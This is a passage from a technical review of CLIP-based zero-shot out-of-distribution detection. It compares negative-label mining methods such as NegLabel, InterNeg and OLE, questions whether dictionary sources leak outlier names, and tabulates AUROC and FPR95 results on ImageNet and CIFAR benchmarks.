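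Reproducing these results probably requires applying the paper's temperature of 1 on top of CLIP's own logit scale of 100. If the logit scale itself were 1, almost every image would score near 0.33 with 1,000 ID labels and 2,000 negative labels, and the method would treat nearly all images as confident outliers.

Selection by text distance is still in use. *NegAS* (2026) detects unknown objects within an image. It has a language model propose candidate labels, then keeps those whose text is least similar to the ID labels. This needs no ID photos, which may matter more to some users than the 0.3 points.

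### Does the dictionary already contain the answers?

Mining labels from a dictionary means the developer doesn't have to predict the outliers, but it still relies on some prior knowledge. Benchmark outliers are mostly ordinary things, and a dictionary already names most of those. Jiang and colleagues accept that WordNet may contain the names of the outlier classes. They consider this fair if the vocabulary is large enough, and compare it to testing CLIP on tasks related to what it saw in training.

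The argument is reasonable for a system that will encounter everyday objects. It is weaker for one that looks for an unusual fault in a machine part, because the fault may have no common name. The benchmark results could then overstate how well mining works.

The results for separate outlier sets suggest that the benefit depends on which subjects the dictionary covers well. The table gives AUROCs for the counting detector (which uses no ID labels when scoring), NegLabel, and p(in) with the true outlier names.

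| Outlier set | Count of matching negative labels | NegLabel | True outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 98.97% | 99.49% | 99.57% |
| SUN | 75.98% | 95.49% | 98.37% |
| Places | 62.04% | 91.64% | 94.28% |
| Textures | 75.47% | 90.22% | 95.30% |
| **Average** | **78.12%** | **94.21%** | **96.88%** |

The iNaturalist outliers in this benchmark are plants, while many ImageNet classes are animals or everyday objects. Counting matches with the mined words is enough to recognise almost all the plants, and the true names add practically nothing. The mined list evidently contains some very specific plant names, since Xu, Xu and colleagues quote "genus lepidobotrys" and "dwarf golden chinkapin" as examples of negative labels. For scenes and textures, the true names score about three to five points higher than the mined words.

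The true-name test is also relevant to the logit scale, which is missing from the 2021 paper. Jiang and colleagues say that the original implementation used a temperature of 1, which contradicts the earlier guess of a scale of 100. They measured an average AUROC of 84.91% on ImageNet with a temperature of 1, against 96.88% with a scale of 100. But they may have inferred the temperature of 1 from the published formula, which doesn't include a temperature, so their statement doesn't establish what Fort and colleagues used for CIFAR.

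Ding and Pang deleted every dictionary label that overlapped with the class names of the ID or outlier datasets, so OLE's good results don't depend on exact names. But they report no results from before the deletion, so we can't tell how much including those names would change performance.

Deleting exact names also leaves closely related words in the list. Ding and Pang repeated their test with the class names of ImageNet-21K, again after removing overlaps. FPR95 on iNaturalist was 0.89%, compared with 7.61% for the list of common nouns, probably because ImageNet-21K has many plant categories. A stricter test would remove synonyms and whole families of related words, then replace them with other words at a similar distance from the ID labels.

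Changing the dictionary gives some indirect evidence. Jiang and colleagues report the figures for Wikipedia titles, and Xu, Xu and colleagues report the others.

| Source of candidate words | NegLabel: AUROC | NegLabel: FPR95 | InterNeg: AUROC | InterNeg: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 94.21% | 25.40% | 97.43% | 14.04% |
| Part-of-Speech list | 92.71% | 32.12% | 95.98% | 18.41% |
| Common-20K | 90.50% | 43.02% | 94.58% | 28.77% |
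| English Wikipedia titles | 88.16% | 47.78% | not tested | not tested |

The choice of word source changes the error rates a great deal, although the ranking of the methods stays the same and both teams describe their methods as robust to this choice. InterNeg accepts twice as many outliers with Common-20K as with WordNet. NegLabel with Common-20K or Wikipedia titles has a lower AUROC than MCM, which needs no dictionary. These lists differ in many ways besides the names they contain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outlier names, but it does show that the choice of dictionary affects which outliers the detector will recognise.

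### Results on ImageNet in 2026

InterNeg has the highest AUROC in Xu, Xu and colleagues' comparison on the four standard ImageNet outlier sets. That comparison also includes CSP, a 2024 method that enlarges NegLabel's pool of candidate words. The table adds OLE and the true-name result from the other papers.

| Method | CLIP model | Training or fitting | Data besides the ID names | AUROC | FPR95 |
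|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | ViT-B/16 | none | none | 90.82% | 43.93% |
| NegLabel | ViT-B/16 | none | WordNet | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| CLIPN with OLE | ViT-B/16, trained on different data | second text encoder | captioned images, list of nouns | 94.51% | 24.12% |
| CLIPScope | ViT-B/16 | none | WordNet, earlier test images | 95.30% | 20.88% |
| CSP | ViT-B/16 | none | enlarged word list | 95.76% | 17.51% |
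| AdaNeg | ViT-B/16 | none | WordNet, earlier test images | 96.66% | 18.92% |
| p(in) with true names | ViT-B/16 | none | names of the outlier classes | 96.88% | 14.69% |
| InterNeg | ViT-B/16 | text vectors for some test images | WordNet, 16 photos per ID class, earlier test images | 97.43% | 14.04% |

InterNeg slightly outperforms the detector given the outliers' true names, so those names don't set an upper limit on performance. A vector fitted to an actual outlier can represent its appearance more precisely than a word can. Among the methods that choose labels using only text and don't learn from test images, CSP did best, but it still classifies about one outlier in six as in-distribution. A larger CLIP model doesn't help much, as InterNeg's AUROC with ViT-L/14 is also 97.43%.

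Near-OOD images remain much harder to detect. On SSB-hard and NINCO, two outlier sets whose images resemble ImageNet classes, average AUROC was 60.11% for MCM, 75.18% for NegLabel and 82.20% for InterNeg. InterNeg still had an FPR95 of 65.43%.

Results on the CIFAR test from 2021 are similar. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, InterNeg reached an AUROC of 84.19% and OLE reached 88.66%. Fort and colleagues had reached 94.68% with the ten true outlier names and the smaller ViT-B/32. With the datasets swapped, OLE reached 95.64%, about a point higher than with the true names, while InterNeg reached 91.81%.
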